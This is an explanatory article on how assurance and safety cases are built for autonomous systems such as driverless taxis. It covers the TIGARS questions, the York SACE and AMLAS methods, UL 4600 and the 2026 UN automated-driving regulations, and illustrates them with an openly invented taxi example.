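# What an assurance case for an autonomous system must cover: operating environment, required trust and systemic interdependencies

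## What an assurance case is and why autonomy makes one harder to write

An assurance case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that justifies confidence in a system for a stated use. It supports a decision, usually whether the system may go into use in a given place from a given date. The developer or operator normally writes it, and a regulator, a customer or the company's own management reads it before deciding. When it concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. British nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military equipment have needed safety cases for decades. Engineers are now trying to write them for machines that choose their own actions, especially driverless cars.

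An assurance case can inform other decisions besides whether to deploy a system. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, includes decisions about whether to accept the basic design concept, make later changes, look for more evidence or retire the system. It also says that a case that fails to establish its main claim can still be good, because the reader learns from it that the system is not ready.

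### Claims, arguments and evidence

A hypothetical company wants to run fifty driverless taxis in one city. The cars will operate at any hour, but only in the inner districts, on streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, and not in snow or thick fog. Staff in a control room can advise a car over the mobile network when it gets stuck, but they cannot steer it. The city's transport authority must decide whether the service may open next month.

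A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, whose definition the working group adopts, also requires a claim to limit the property's value and the uncertainty about that value, and to hold for a stated period under stated conditions. "The taxis are safe" meets none of these requirements. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, the report of the TIGARS project, that top claims of this kind are too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. The writer therefore breaks them into sub-claims until evidence can support or refute each one. Evidence is factual material such as test results, logs and analyses. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a claim that the writer asserts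 without justification.

For the taxis, one strand of the case might look like this (the figures are invented too):

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The service is safe enough to carry the public in the inner districts from next month. |
| Sub-claim | During the first six months, in all permitted weather, a taxi fails to give way to a pedestrian on a marked crossing at most once in 10,000 encounters (95% confidence). |
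| Evidence | Logs of 30,000 such encounters, with a safety driver aboard and no failure. |
| Argument | If the true failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, a clean run of 30,000 would have less than a 5% chance of happening. |
| Assumption | The logged encounters resemble those that the service will meet, and the outcome of one does not affect the next. |

The arithmetic is simple, since $(1 - 0.0001)^{30000} \approx 0.0498$, just under 5%. The argument depends mostly on the assumption. The company may have gathered its logs in summer, the safety driver may have braked a few times before the car could fail, or the software may have changed since. In any of these cases, the 30,000 encounters would be evidence about something other than the service that will open. The working group therefore expects writers to justify any difference between the conditions in which the evidence was gathered and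 the conditions of the claim.

Good behaviour at crossings also does not show that a taxi service is safe unless the other sub-claims cover the remaining ways a taxi could hurt somebody, and the claim that they do needs its own support. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a side claim. They restrict the steps in an argument to five types, drawn from an analysis of real safety cases: splitting a claim into parts, defining a vague term more exactly, computing or proving a value, attaching evidence directly, and substituting a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent one. A company uses the last type when it offers last year's test results as evidence for this year's software, and the side claim is that the two versions are equivalent. In logic, an argument is valid if true premises could not lead to a false conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Inferring future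 behaviour on the street from past logs is inductive, so even true premises make the conclusion only probable.

A writer who looks only for supporting evidence will generally find some. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, advises engineers to also try to make the system misbehave. It treats a complete absence of bad results as a sign that nobody looked hard enough.

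### Basic terms

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a taxi pulling away while a passenger still has one foot on the kerb. The working group's glossary defines safety as freedom from risk of harm "which is not tolerable", so a safe system may still carry some risk. Security concerns people who deliberately cause trouble. Safety and security overlap because a security weakness can create a hazard, for example by letting an intruder brake fifty taxis at once.

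Trust is what passengers and the authority place in the service, and trustworthiness is how far the service deserves it. A company can win trust with advertising, but an assurance case is meant to address trustworthiness.

Dstl defines autonomy as the characteristic of a system that uses artificial intelligence to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions. Dstl distinguishes this from high automation by the system's ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to operate. For the taxis, these are the inner districts, the slower streets and the absence of snow and thick fog. A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue. Bloomfield and colleagues described it in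 2020 as defining when a vehicle must pass to manual use, which does not work for a taxi with no driver. Stopping can also create a new hazard, for example when a taxi halts across a tram line.

### How safety cases came about

*Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the practice of writing assurance cases to the nuclear industry, after the accident at Windscale in the late 1950s. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, also places its origins in the nuclear industry of that decade. Later accidents spread the practice. The 1974 explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough profoundly influenced British control of major hazards on land, according to Barrell (1992), then head of the national regulator's offshore safety division. The decisive event offshore was the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's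 inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Cullen thought the case should first of all assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic and thorough, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016).

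The alternative to a safety case is a rulebook, and *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) sets out the faults that British regulators had come to see in rulebooks. A company that has done everything the rules require has met its legal duty even if the rules turn out to be inadequate, so responsibility for safety shifts from the company to the regulator. Rules are also based on past experience, so they suit an innovative industry badly, and they preserve what was best practice when they were written. Under the goal-based approach that replaced many such rules, the regulator sets the goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and has to show that it has.

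According to Bloomfield and Bishop, the first standard to explicitly require a safety case for software was the 1997 edition of the British defence standard Def Stan 00-55. Their consultancy, Adelard, drafted the safety case requirements in the defence standards. In the same decade, researchers at the University of York and Adelard each developed a format for the written argument. York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram in which goals branch into smaller goals and end in evidence. Adelard's format is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Both resemble the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 account of how people justify claims outside formal logic, by giving data and a "warrant" that connects the data to the claim.

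Until then, engineers had mostly argued in free text, but *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) notes that nothing guarantees an engineer will write clearly. Diagrams became common, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Bloomfield and Bishop still saw some value in prose because context and assumptions are often too rich to express in a diagram. CAE leaves more room for narrative.

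Safety cases broadened into assurance cases because the method of supporting a claim with argument and evidence is not specific to safety. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, already use the broader term for any documented case that a system will meet its critical requirements. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) has since applied the form to ethics, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies it to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer the broader term for autonomous vehicles. Safety is a property of the whole system, so the software that recognises pedestrians is neither safe nor unsafe on its own, but somebody still needs justified confidence that it works correctly within that system.

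### Where autonomy strains the method

A conventional case depends on a chain of requirements. Engineers start from what the system should do, work down to precise statements of how each part should do it, test the parts, and reason back up. For the taxi's brakes, a specification gives the force and the delay, and a tester measures both. No comparable specification exists for recognising a pedestrian. Instead, the developers show a learning algorithm many labelled images, and it forms an approximate mapping from image to label. Dstl's guide describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements and warns that the algorithm may also learn patterns that nobody wanted. This weakens the link between the high-level intention and the behaviour that engineers can test, so even good pieces of evidence no longer fit together as they would for an ordinary system.

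When TIGARS reported, Bloomfield and colleagues judged the methods for verifying learned components too immature to support claims about how such components behave. One of their examples is pointwise robustness, the property that small changes to one particular input leave the output unchanged. An engineer might prove this for one photograph of a cyclist and still know very little about how the component will respond to the next cyclist. For part of the problem, they suggest a safety monitor, a simpler component that watches the complex one and intervenes near a safety limit. Aircraft, railways and nuclear plants already use this approach. It works only if engineers can find a region of behaviour that is safe, useful and easy to describe. A monitor that stops the taxi whenever anything is within three metres would be simple to assure, but the taxi could not get through a queue of traffic.

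The openness of the environment makes this worse. People value autonomous systems because they can cope with the unexpected, but Dstl points out that this ability also makes their behaviour hard to vouch for. The ODD keeps the taxis out of snow, but it does not list everything that may turn up on a dry street in the permitted districts, such as a burst water main or a police officer directing traffic by hand. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a September 2024 workshop at which representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed inspection robots. The workshop's findings included the need to show that the description of the operating domain and its boundaries is complete and correct. The railway group gave trespassers as an example of an outside factor that human-operated systems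 often handle better.

The assurance of ordinary cars has long relied implicitly on human drivers to deal with much of what the designers failed to foresee. Without a driver, the case has to account for all of it. The workshop report shows the difficulty, because it calls for both safety mechanisms that allow for the absence of human oversight and evidence that human operators can step in when needed. The taxi company might meet the second demand with its control room, but it would then also have to justify its reliance on the mobile network and its staffing for times when several cars get stuck at once. Dstl notes that responsibility also becomes harder to trace when a system under human supervision does harm that the supervisor never intended.

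For assurance, engineers in most of the car industry can rely on standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles. In early 2020, when the first generation of autonomous vehicles was already entering use, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that nobody could rely on standards for learned components, and they doubted that standards were enough for the whole vehicle. By August 2021 the SCSC working group could list UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that is built around a safety case. At the 2024 workshop, however, the railway group still complained that the lack of established standards for autonomous robots complicated regulatory approval.

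Engineers disagree about the minimum an assurance case must contain, and no accepted standard settles the question. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a short list of questions that every case for an autonomous system should answer. UL 4600 prescribes topics in far more detail, while the SCSC working group observes that no structure or format is universally agreed. Engineers also disagree about who should decide. Goal-based regulation leaves the demonstration to the operator, so the taxi company would choose much of the argument on which its own permission depends. A regulator could set the minimum contents instead, but its staff may understand the technology less well than the company does.

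## The view that a case should answer four questions

Robin Bloomfield, Heidy Khlaaf and their colleagues on the TIGARS project thought that the minimum should be a list of questions, which a writer may answer with whatever arguments and evidence suit the system. Bloomfield and colleagues ask that every case for an autonomous system address at least four points:

1. what the system is, and the environment and ecosystem it will operate in;
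2. how much trust it needs, considering interdependencies and systemic risks;
3. whether it is trustworthy enough for initial deployment;
4. whether it will stay trustworthy as the environment changes, threats evolve and things fail.

The ecosystem means the organisations, infrastructure and services that the system depends on and those that depend on it. The taxi company would first have to decide whether "the system" is the car or the whole service, including the control room, and then describe the streets, people and networks around it. The trust needed covers both how good the service must be and how sure the authority must be that it is that good. Interdependencies matter because fifty taxis that share one mobile network may all stop at once, which can close a district even if one stopped car would be harmless. The company can then compare what it can show today with what it needs to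 show. Continued trustworthiness is also part of the minimum, so a company with an excellent case for opening day still falls short if it does not explain how it will handle software updates or new kinds of attack.

The order of the questions matters because, as Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) observe in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, nobody can judge how much trust a technology needs until somebody states what it will be used for. Many developers instead try out technologies on an experimental vehicle and settle on a product later. A car in a small trial and an identical car in a city's main transport service need very different levels of trust, so Bloomfield and colleagues want early trials to reflect the eventual scale. They accept that a company could discover its requirements as it goes along, but warn that it may end up with something that does not scale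 or that nobody can deploy at all.

### The template case

The TIGARS report includes an outline case for a generic autonomous vehicle. Its top claim is that there is high confidence that the "system meets key properties". Bloomfield and colleagues concede that this is vague, so the writer must first make it precise by saying what the system is and which properties count. The properties might come from the European Union expert group's ethical principles for AI or from principles that the industry has agreed. Because the writer describes the system at this first step, the template has no separate branch for that description.

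The next question is what trust the system needs, which the case should answer with requirements for safety, security and resilience (the ability to adapt and recover). These requirements depend on the use, so a slow shuttle on a restricted site and an automated chauffeur on a motorway need different functions and levels of performance. Security also involves systemic risk, and the paper's example is the loss of mobility services across a whole city.

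In this view, the argument for initial trustworthiness first divides the vehicle into components, then divides the claims about each component by attribute, such as timing or reliability. The components come first because some attributes of the whole vehicle, including safety, do not apply to a single component. Each component then needs three claims: that its required behaviour has been validly defined, that it behaves that way when deployed, and that it will continue to do so. These claims correspond to the questions about trust needed, initial trustworthiness and continued trustworthiness, applied to each component.

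One branch extends down to a learned sensor, such as the taxi's pedestrian detector. It covers the learned algorithm separately from the ordinary software platform that runs it, because either can fail. The evidence comes from tests, static analysis (examining program code without running it) and mathematical proof, and a safety monitor is added so that less depends on the sensor. For the future, the template includes claims that somebody will detect the need for a change and take responsibility for it, that agreed changes are adequate, and that the developers implement them. For the sensor, the changes include new training data, new learning tools and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

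A real case would need to go well beyond the template in justifying that the vehicle can be deployed, partly because designs and software versions change, but the authors placed that justification outside the project. The template also omits the claim that the supply chain is trustworthy, although the authors call this claim necessary and the vehicles they have in mind contain bought-in image recognition and laser sensors. The template could show the city's transport authority where in a case to answer "may the service open next month?", but it contains no worked example.

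Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) went further and wrote a set of safety case templates for Dstl, with an autonomous vehicle carrying equipment over reasonably well-managed ground and a surveillance drone in mind. The top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe". The argument for it is that the safety requirements capture all the necessary behaviour, the system meets them at deployment, and it will continue to meet them. The set includes detailed templates for requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later adaptation.

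In the requirements template, the writer must show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. The taxi company's requirement to give way on marked crossings could be valid and clearly written, but the set of requirements would still be incomplete if nobody had thought about passengers opening a door into a cyclist's path. Learned components make this harder. An engineer may be unable to trace a requirement to anything more specific than an entire neural network or a broad set of training data. No one can fully guarantee that a learned component meets its requirements, so the authors recommend defining a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible.

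A legal template for a will leaves only the details to fill in, while a word processor's document template handles the routine parts and leaves the thinking to the user. The report describes its own templates as "scaffolding", closer to the second kind. They did not fully cover how people, learned components and ordinary software work together, or the platforms on which learned components run. Experts from Britain, the United States and Germany criticised parts of the templates at two workshops, though the report says they were well received. Applying the templates to a specific vehicle was still the next step, so the report is evidence that specialists found the structure sensible, but not that using it led to a safe decision.

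### Five blocks and the side claim

Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, introduced the five types of argument step that the TIGARS report uses. They called the steps blocks and hoped to simplify cases by standardising them. The taxi case might use the blocks, each with its side claim, as follows:

| Block | Step in the taxi case | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
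| Concretion (a vague term gets an exact meaning) | "Safe enough" becomes a set of limits on harm in the first six months. | The limits capture what the authority means by "safe enough". |
| Decomposition (a claim splits into parts) | The claim about harm becomes one claim for each hazard, such as crossings, doors and collisions with other cars. | The list of hazards is complete and covers their combinations. |
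| Calculation (a value follows by computation or proof) | The company multiplies the failure rate per encounter by the number of encounters to get failures per day. | The rate holds on the routes and at the hours that the fleet will serve. |
| Substitution (an equivalent object takes the place of the first) | A claim about taxis with a safety driver stands in for the claim about taxis without one. | The drivers' presence made no difference to the outcomes. |
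| Evidence incorporation (evidence supports a claim directly) | The logs support the claim that test cars met 30,000 pedestrians on crossings and gave way every time. | The logs are complete and accurate. |

Bloomfield later developed the method further with John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, under the name Assurance 2.0. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), they want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the claim above must be true if the sub-claims and the side claim are true. The step from past logs to future streets is inductive. The company can make it deductive by adding side claims that the drivers made no difference and that the new routes resemble the old ones. The doubt remains, but it is now about specific claims for which the authority can demand evidence.

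Some side claims will have no support. For these, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two authors, proposes a "something missing here" side claim, which has no evidence under it and stays in the case as a reminder that the step is imperfect. The TIGARS report often leaves side claims out of its diagrams to save space, but says that a real case would have to state and justify them. The published template therefore shows the structure of the argument but omits most of the places where it could fail.

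Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what evidence is from what it means. "The cars met 30,000 pedestrians and gave way every time" is a measured claim. A substitution step uses statistical theory to get from there to the useful claim, "The failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence." That step should state the assumption that one encounter does not affect the next. If the company attached its logs directly to the useful claim, readers could easily miss the assumption.

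### The questions restated in 2024

In November 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute held a conference in Berkeley on the safety frameworks that AI companies write for their most advanced models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, gave this audience a revised set of questions:

- what counts as the system;
- how good its behaviour must be;
- how its criticality should change the way engineers develop it;
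- how far anyone should trust the result.

Criticality is roughly how much harm a failure could do. The question about it is new, and the authors answer that a team needs different methods, not just more effort with the same ones, to get from everyday reliability to the reliability of a critical system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that testing alone is not enough because decisions that demand very high confidence require engineers to thoroughly understand how the critical components work inside. Nobody has that understanding of a learned pedestrian detector. The authors' most recent statement, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), proposes treating such components in self-driving cars as untrusted black boxes that something else checks while the car is running. It also calls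 for regulators to look at the deployed system and its application, not only the AI model.

The 2024 version no longer has a separate question about continued trustworthiness. It still discusses change and recovery under the question of how good the system has to be, and the frequent updating of cases under the question of how much to trust it. But a company that used the 2024 questions as a checklist could overlook continued trustworthiness more easily than one that used the 2020 list.

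Bloomfield and Rushby set the questions against a simplified account of how engineers make traditional critical systems safe, with aircraft flight control as the main example. It has eight steps:

1. **Environment.** Describe the world in which the system will work, including the people and other systems it interacts with.
2. **System requirements.** State what effects the system should have on that environment.
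3. **Hazard analysis.** Find the circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm.
4. **Safety requirements.** Set constraints on the system requirements, acceptable failure rates and the layers of protection needed.
5. **Requirements validation.** Check that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate every hazard.
6. **System specification.** Describe how the system will work, and reopen the earlier steps if this reveals a new hazard.
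7. **Implementation and verification.** Build the system and establish that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
8. **Assurance case.** Show that all this work is enough to justify the top safety claim.

Engineers repeat the early steps several times. If they add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, for example, they address one hazard but must then consider what happens when the suppression system fails.

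According to the paper, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a verification failure, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing, and makes little use of mathematical proof. The paper traces all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, where the underlying problem may lie in the environment, the requirements, the hazard analysis or the organisation. Its example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. In this account, the software met its specification, but the requirements were wrong. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor, and the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of such a fault.

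If they are right, a minimum list should begin with the system, its surroundings and the trust it needs, because mistakes in those matters have brought aircraft down. But the claim is very broad, and the authors cite no survey of accidents to support it. It can also apply only to accidents in which an aircraft's systems were at fault, since pilots and weather cause others. The aviation record also doesn't show that verification will be the easy part for driverless taxis. Aircraft engineers can verify flight software because they know what it should do and how it does it, but the authors themselves say that specification and verification are difficult for systems built on machine learning. A taxi company therefore shares the aviation industry's problem with requirements and also has a verification problem that the industry has largely avoided.

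Researchers outside this group also think work on requirements is incomplete. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) find that assurance for AI-based autonomous systems still falls short of what conventional safety-critical systems achieve. They recommend causal models of the system and its environment, so that engineers can state more rigorously whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

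### Why ask questions, and what it costs

The best argument for the four questions is that they remain usable when the technology changes. A standard written for conventional software may require a developer to test every branch of the code, but a learned pedestrian detector can pass that test and still miss pedestrians, so the developer learns almost nothing about the danger by complying. If the developer must instead support the claim that the car notices pedestrians, the lack of good evidence becomes obvious. The questions also apply equally to drones, shuttles, cars and future designs.

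Bloomfield and colleagues used an outline case for an experimental vehicle, working down from the top claims to see what evidence they needed and up from the available techniques to see what evidence they could get. This led them to judge the proof methods for learned components immature. Static analysis also found faults in YOLO, widely used open-source software for recognising objects in images. One group of faults could have loaded incorrect but plausible values for the neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The software might then have run normally but recognised objects badly.

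The YOLO result supports the approach less strongly than the finding about proof methods does. Following a rule to run static analysis on all the code would have exposed the same faults in YOLO, probably with less effort. But no rule could have required a proof technique that did not yet exist, and the developers discovered the need for one by trying to support a claim. Bloomfield and his co-authors do not want to do away with rules. For systems that could do very significant harm, Bloomfield and Rushby consider compliance with rules, demonstrated behaviour and the search for vulnerabilities all relevant, and find arguments about behaviour the most compelling.

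*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a later paper on robots, recommends that the top claim identify the exact system and model versions, the tasks, the operating domain, who has authority over the system, and the criteria for acceptable risk. It also recommends stating which changes or observations would require restricting the system or validating it again. Much of this corresponds to the TIGARS questions, but the paper adds that the claim itself should include the criteria for acceptable risk.

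Neither list specifies what the criterion should be. In the 2021 templates, "acceptably safe" means that the system meets its safety requirements well enough for the people responsible to sign them off, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard the tolerable level of risk as a social and political matter. In the taxi case, if each taxi meets 200 pedestrians a day on marked crossings (another invented figure), the fleet has 10,000 encounters a day, and a limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters permits an average of one failure to give way every day. Most of these failures would probably injure nobody, but the company could support every claim and side claim in its argument and still be asking to run a service that frightens a pedestrian every day. Asking how good the system has to be should make this figure explicit, but somebody else has to decide whether it is acceptable.

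The approach also depends heavily on skilled people. Bloomfield and Rushby say that writing and validating good safety requirements is extremely difficult, that analysing hazards is even harder, and that the whole process needs human skill and experience. Few people had these skills when TIGARS reported. Bloomfield and colleagues had trained 50 engineers in their newer methods and had 200 on a waiting list, and some of the companies entering the field knew AI well but were unfamiliar with classical safety engineering.

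One remedy would be for specialists to do more of the reasoning in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that standards bodies should supply "theories", self-contained, reviewed arguments for particular assurance methods that a writer can insert into a case. A taxi company could then cite an approved argument about what a certain kind of test shows, and would only have to justify using it. This works where the theories exist, as they do for established ways of testing conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI evaluation methods still lack theories that would support behavioural claims with quantifiable confidence. The people who write and read a case for a learned component must therefore judge for themselves what each test result means, and they must also notice what the case leaves out. An official cannot use the four questions to identify a hazard missing from the taxi company's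 list, so she has to rely on her own experience or that of colleagues who have seen other services fail.

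## The view that the contents should be prescribed

The official could find gaps more easily with a list to check the case against. Supporters of such lists disagree about what to include. Safety engineers at the University of York prescribe activities that developers must carry out, while the American standard UL 4600 prescribes topics that a case must address. Two United Nations instruments from June 2026 prescribe what a manufacturer must demonstrate about a driverless vehicle, and one of them will make a safety case a condition of approval in many countries.

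### Prescribed activities

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) prescribes 31 activities in eight stages, which engineers carry out while they develop the system. York first issued SACE in July 2022, and version 1.1, from July 2026, mostly revises the last stage. SACE covers only what autonomy changes, and it assumes that the company already has an ordinary safety process, in which engineers can trace requirements from the whole vehicle down to its parts.

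Every stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets. The engineers fill the blanks with details of their own system and attach the documents they produced in that stage. The highest-level pattern starts from the claim that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life" and splits it into safety inside and outside the operating context. Black squares mark where the writer must add a separate argument for trusting something the main argument assumes, such as the list of hazards. These arguments serve much the same purpose as side claims, but the York patterns specify where many of them go.

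In Stage 1, which covers the operating context, the engineers first define what the system does by itself. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office delivery robot that cannot load its own packages, so its safety depends partly on the person who loads them. The engineers then write an operational domain model, which is SACE's name for an ODD that need not concern cars. Choosing the level of detail is hard. A model that lists only "doors" doesn't distinguish translucent ones, which some sensors cannot detect, and a model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs to list children and adults separately. But each extra distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse.

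The third task in this stage is to describe operating scenarios, which are sequences of events such as a robot and a person approaching the same corner from opposite directions. Nobody can list every scenario for a city street. If the team overlooks one inside the domain, it won't assess whether that scenario is dangerous, and the design won't address it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want experienced people from a range of backgrounds to review the scenarios, and suggest checking them against records from systems already in operation.

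To fill in the pattern for this stage, the taxi company would claim that its operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. It would also claim, for each element of the domain (pedestrians, marked crossings, rain and so on), that the model specifies that element in enough detail. The official can check these claims one at a time. She will find it much harder to check the claim that the company has included every relevant element, because the evidence is a validation report that records the judgement of the company's own reviewers.

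In stage 2, the engineers identify hazardous scenarios by studying how the system interacts with its surroundings and what decisions it makes. They describe each one by its operating scenario, the state of the environment and the system's decision. For the taxis, an entry might read: "A taxi approaches a marked crossing; low sun is shining into its camera and a pedestrian has stepped out; the taxi decides to keep its speed." This hazard can arise without any part of the taxi failing. The engineers then validate the list and use the pattern to turn the results into an argument that the list is complete and correct.

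Stage 3 produces a safe operating concept, a specification of how the system must behave given its context and its hazards. The taxi company might specify that a taxi slows down before a crossing whenever glare reduces what its camera can see. The company would then argue that a taxi that follows the concept will sufficiently mitigate the hazards from stage 2.

The engineers repeat the next three stages at each level of the design, from the whole vehicle down to its subsystems:

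- In stage 4, they write safety requirements for that level and argue that these preserve the intent of the requirements above.
- In stage 5, they produce the design and justify their decisions.
- In stage 6, they look for hazardous failures that the design itself introduces, and respond by changing the design or adding requirements. A second camera might help with glare, for instance, but the two cameras may disagree.

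For each safety requirement, the engineers make a separate claim that the design addresses it. They support that claim with evidence at the same level, a further claim at the next level down, or both.

Stage 7 covers operation outside the domain. The engineers must show that the system recognises the domain's boundary and crosses it safely in both directions. They must also define a strategy for minimising risk outside the domain and demonstrate that the system follows it. Fog may come down in the middle of a trip, so even if the taxi company excluded thick fog from the domain, it would have to show that its taxis detect the fog in time and respond in a way that minimises the risk to passengers.

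In stage 8, the engineers choose a verification strategy, prepare and justify the tests or analyses, and carry them out. The pattern requires an argument that the evidence is appropriate and trustworthy, so a list of passed tests is not enough. If the engineers find problems at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

SACE stops at the requirements for subsystems. For a learned component such as the taxi's pedestrian detector, it refers engineers to a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages, each with its own pattern:

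1. **Scoping.** Establish what role the component plays in the system, and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. **Requirements.** Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component, and show that the two are equivalent.
3. **Data.** State what the training, validation and test data must contain.
4. **Learning.** Justify how the developers create the model from the data.
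5. **Verification.** Check that the model meets its requirements on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. **Deployment.** Determine whether the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is part of the system.

The scoping stage comes first because the same error can be harmless in one system and deadly in another. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector, which might miss a stop sign or read a sign correctly but misjudge its location. If the sign applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway, the car may stop abruptly on the main carriageway. The detector would still pass a test that checked only whether it had read the sign correctly.

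The six completed patterns make up a safety case for the component, which the company can use as a branch of the case for the taxi. AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples before they go into service. Paterson and colleagues report applications in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, which suggests that quite different teams can follow the method. These applications don't show whether the method made the systems safer.

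SACE also has gaps that matter to the taxi company. Its activities end at deployment, although its top claim covers the system's whole life. It covers how one system interacts with others around it, but not the additional problems that arise when several systems work together. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that somebody has already supplied an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", because they leave that question to separate research.

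### Prescribed topics

UL 4600 leaves the development process largely to the company and focuses on what the finished case addresses. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the original drafting. The first edition appeared in April 2020, the second in 2022 and the third in March 2023.

The standard has chapters on risk assessment, interaction with people, the autonomy functions, software engineering, dependability, data and networks, testing, tools, maintenance and several other subjects. Each chapter consists largely of prompts, which are short statements of matters for the case to address, often with examples and common pitfalls. The prompts come in four grades:

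| Grade | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Address the prompt in every case. |
| Required | Address the prompt unless it is inherently inapplicable, as a prompt about machine learning would be for a system that uses none. |
| Highly recommended | Address the prompt or give a good reason for leaving it out. |
| Recommended | Treat the prompt as a useful suggestion. |

Under UL 4600, the company states its own criteria and argues that it meets them, and an independent assessor checks whether the case conforms to the standard. The standard sets no minimum number of test kilometres, no maximum crash rate and no acceptable level of risk. For example, a prompt about passenger behaviour might lead the taxi company to consider that passengers open doors into the path of cyclists. The company could respond with a sensor, a spoken warning or an argument that the risk is already small.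 It would have to respond, but the standard does not specify which response would be good enough.

Companies can use UL 4600 and SACE together. Hawkins and colleagues appear to recommend this, although their text gives the standard's name as "UL4000".

### Prescribed outcomes

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and falls under a 1958 treaty whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that leaves each country to write the rules into its own law.

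According to the session reports with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Shoosmiths, in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes this as a shift away from prescriptive rules. That is fair for test methods, but the rules do prescribe an outcome and require the manufacturer to demonstrate it in a safety case.

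Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) states that the case must consist of claims, arguments and evidence, and must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The case must cover the whole driving task, so good steering and braking would not make up for poor signalling. The requirements also cover normal traffic, critical situations, system failures and the system's interactions with its users.

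The manufacturer must also describe the system and its ODD. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), proposed guidance on this part of the safety case from a research group at the University of Warwick, points out that the conditions in an ODD depend on each other, down to particular values. A taxi might be able to drive at 50 km/h on a dry road but only at 30 km/h in heavy rain. If the description listed "speeds up to 50 km/h" and "rain" separately, it would permit a combination that nobody had shown to be safe. A second WMG proposal notes that an ODD does not define how traffic behaves, so two cities could have the same streets, speed limits and weather while their pedestrians cross the road quite differently.

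An organisation uses its safety management system to manage risk, and the system must cover the vehicle's whole life. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, the authority should check that the manufacturer's safety policy states principles and objectives, recognises the inherent risks and sets out who is responsible for safety. The policy should also contain evidence of commitment and explain how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety.

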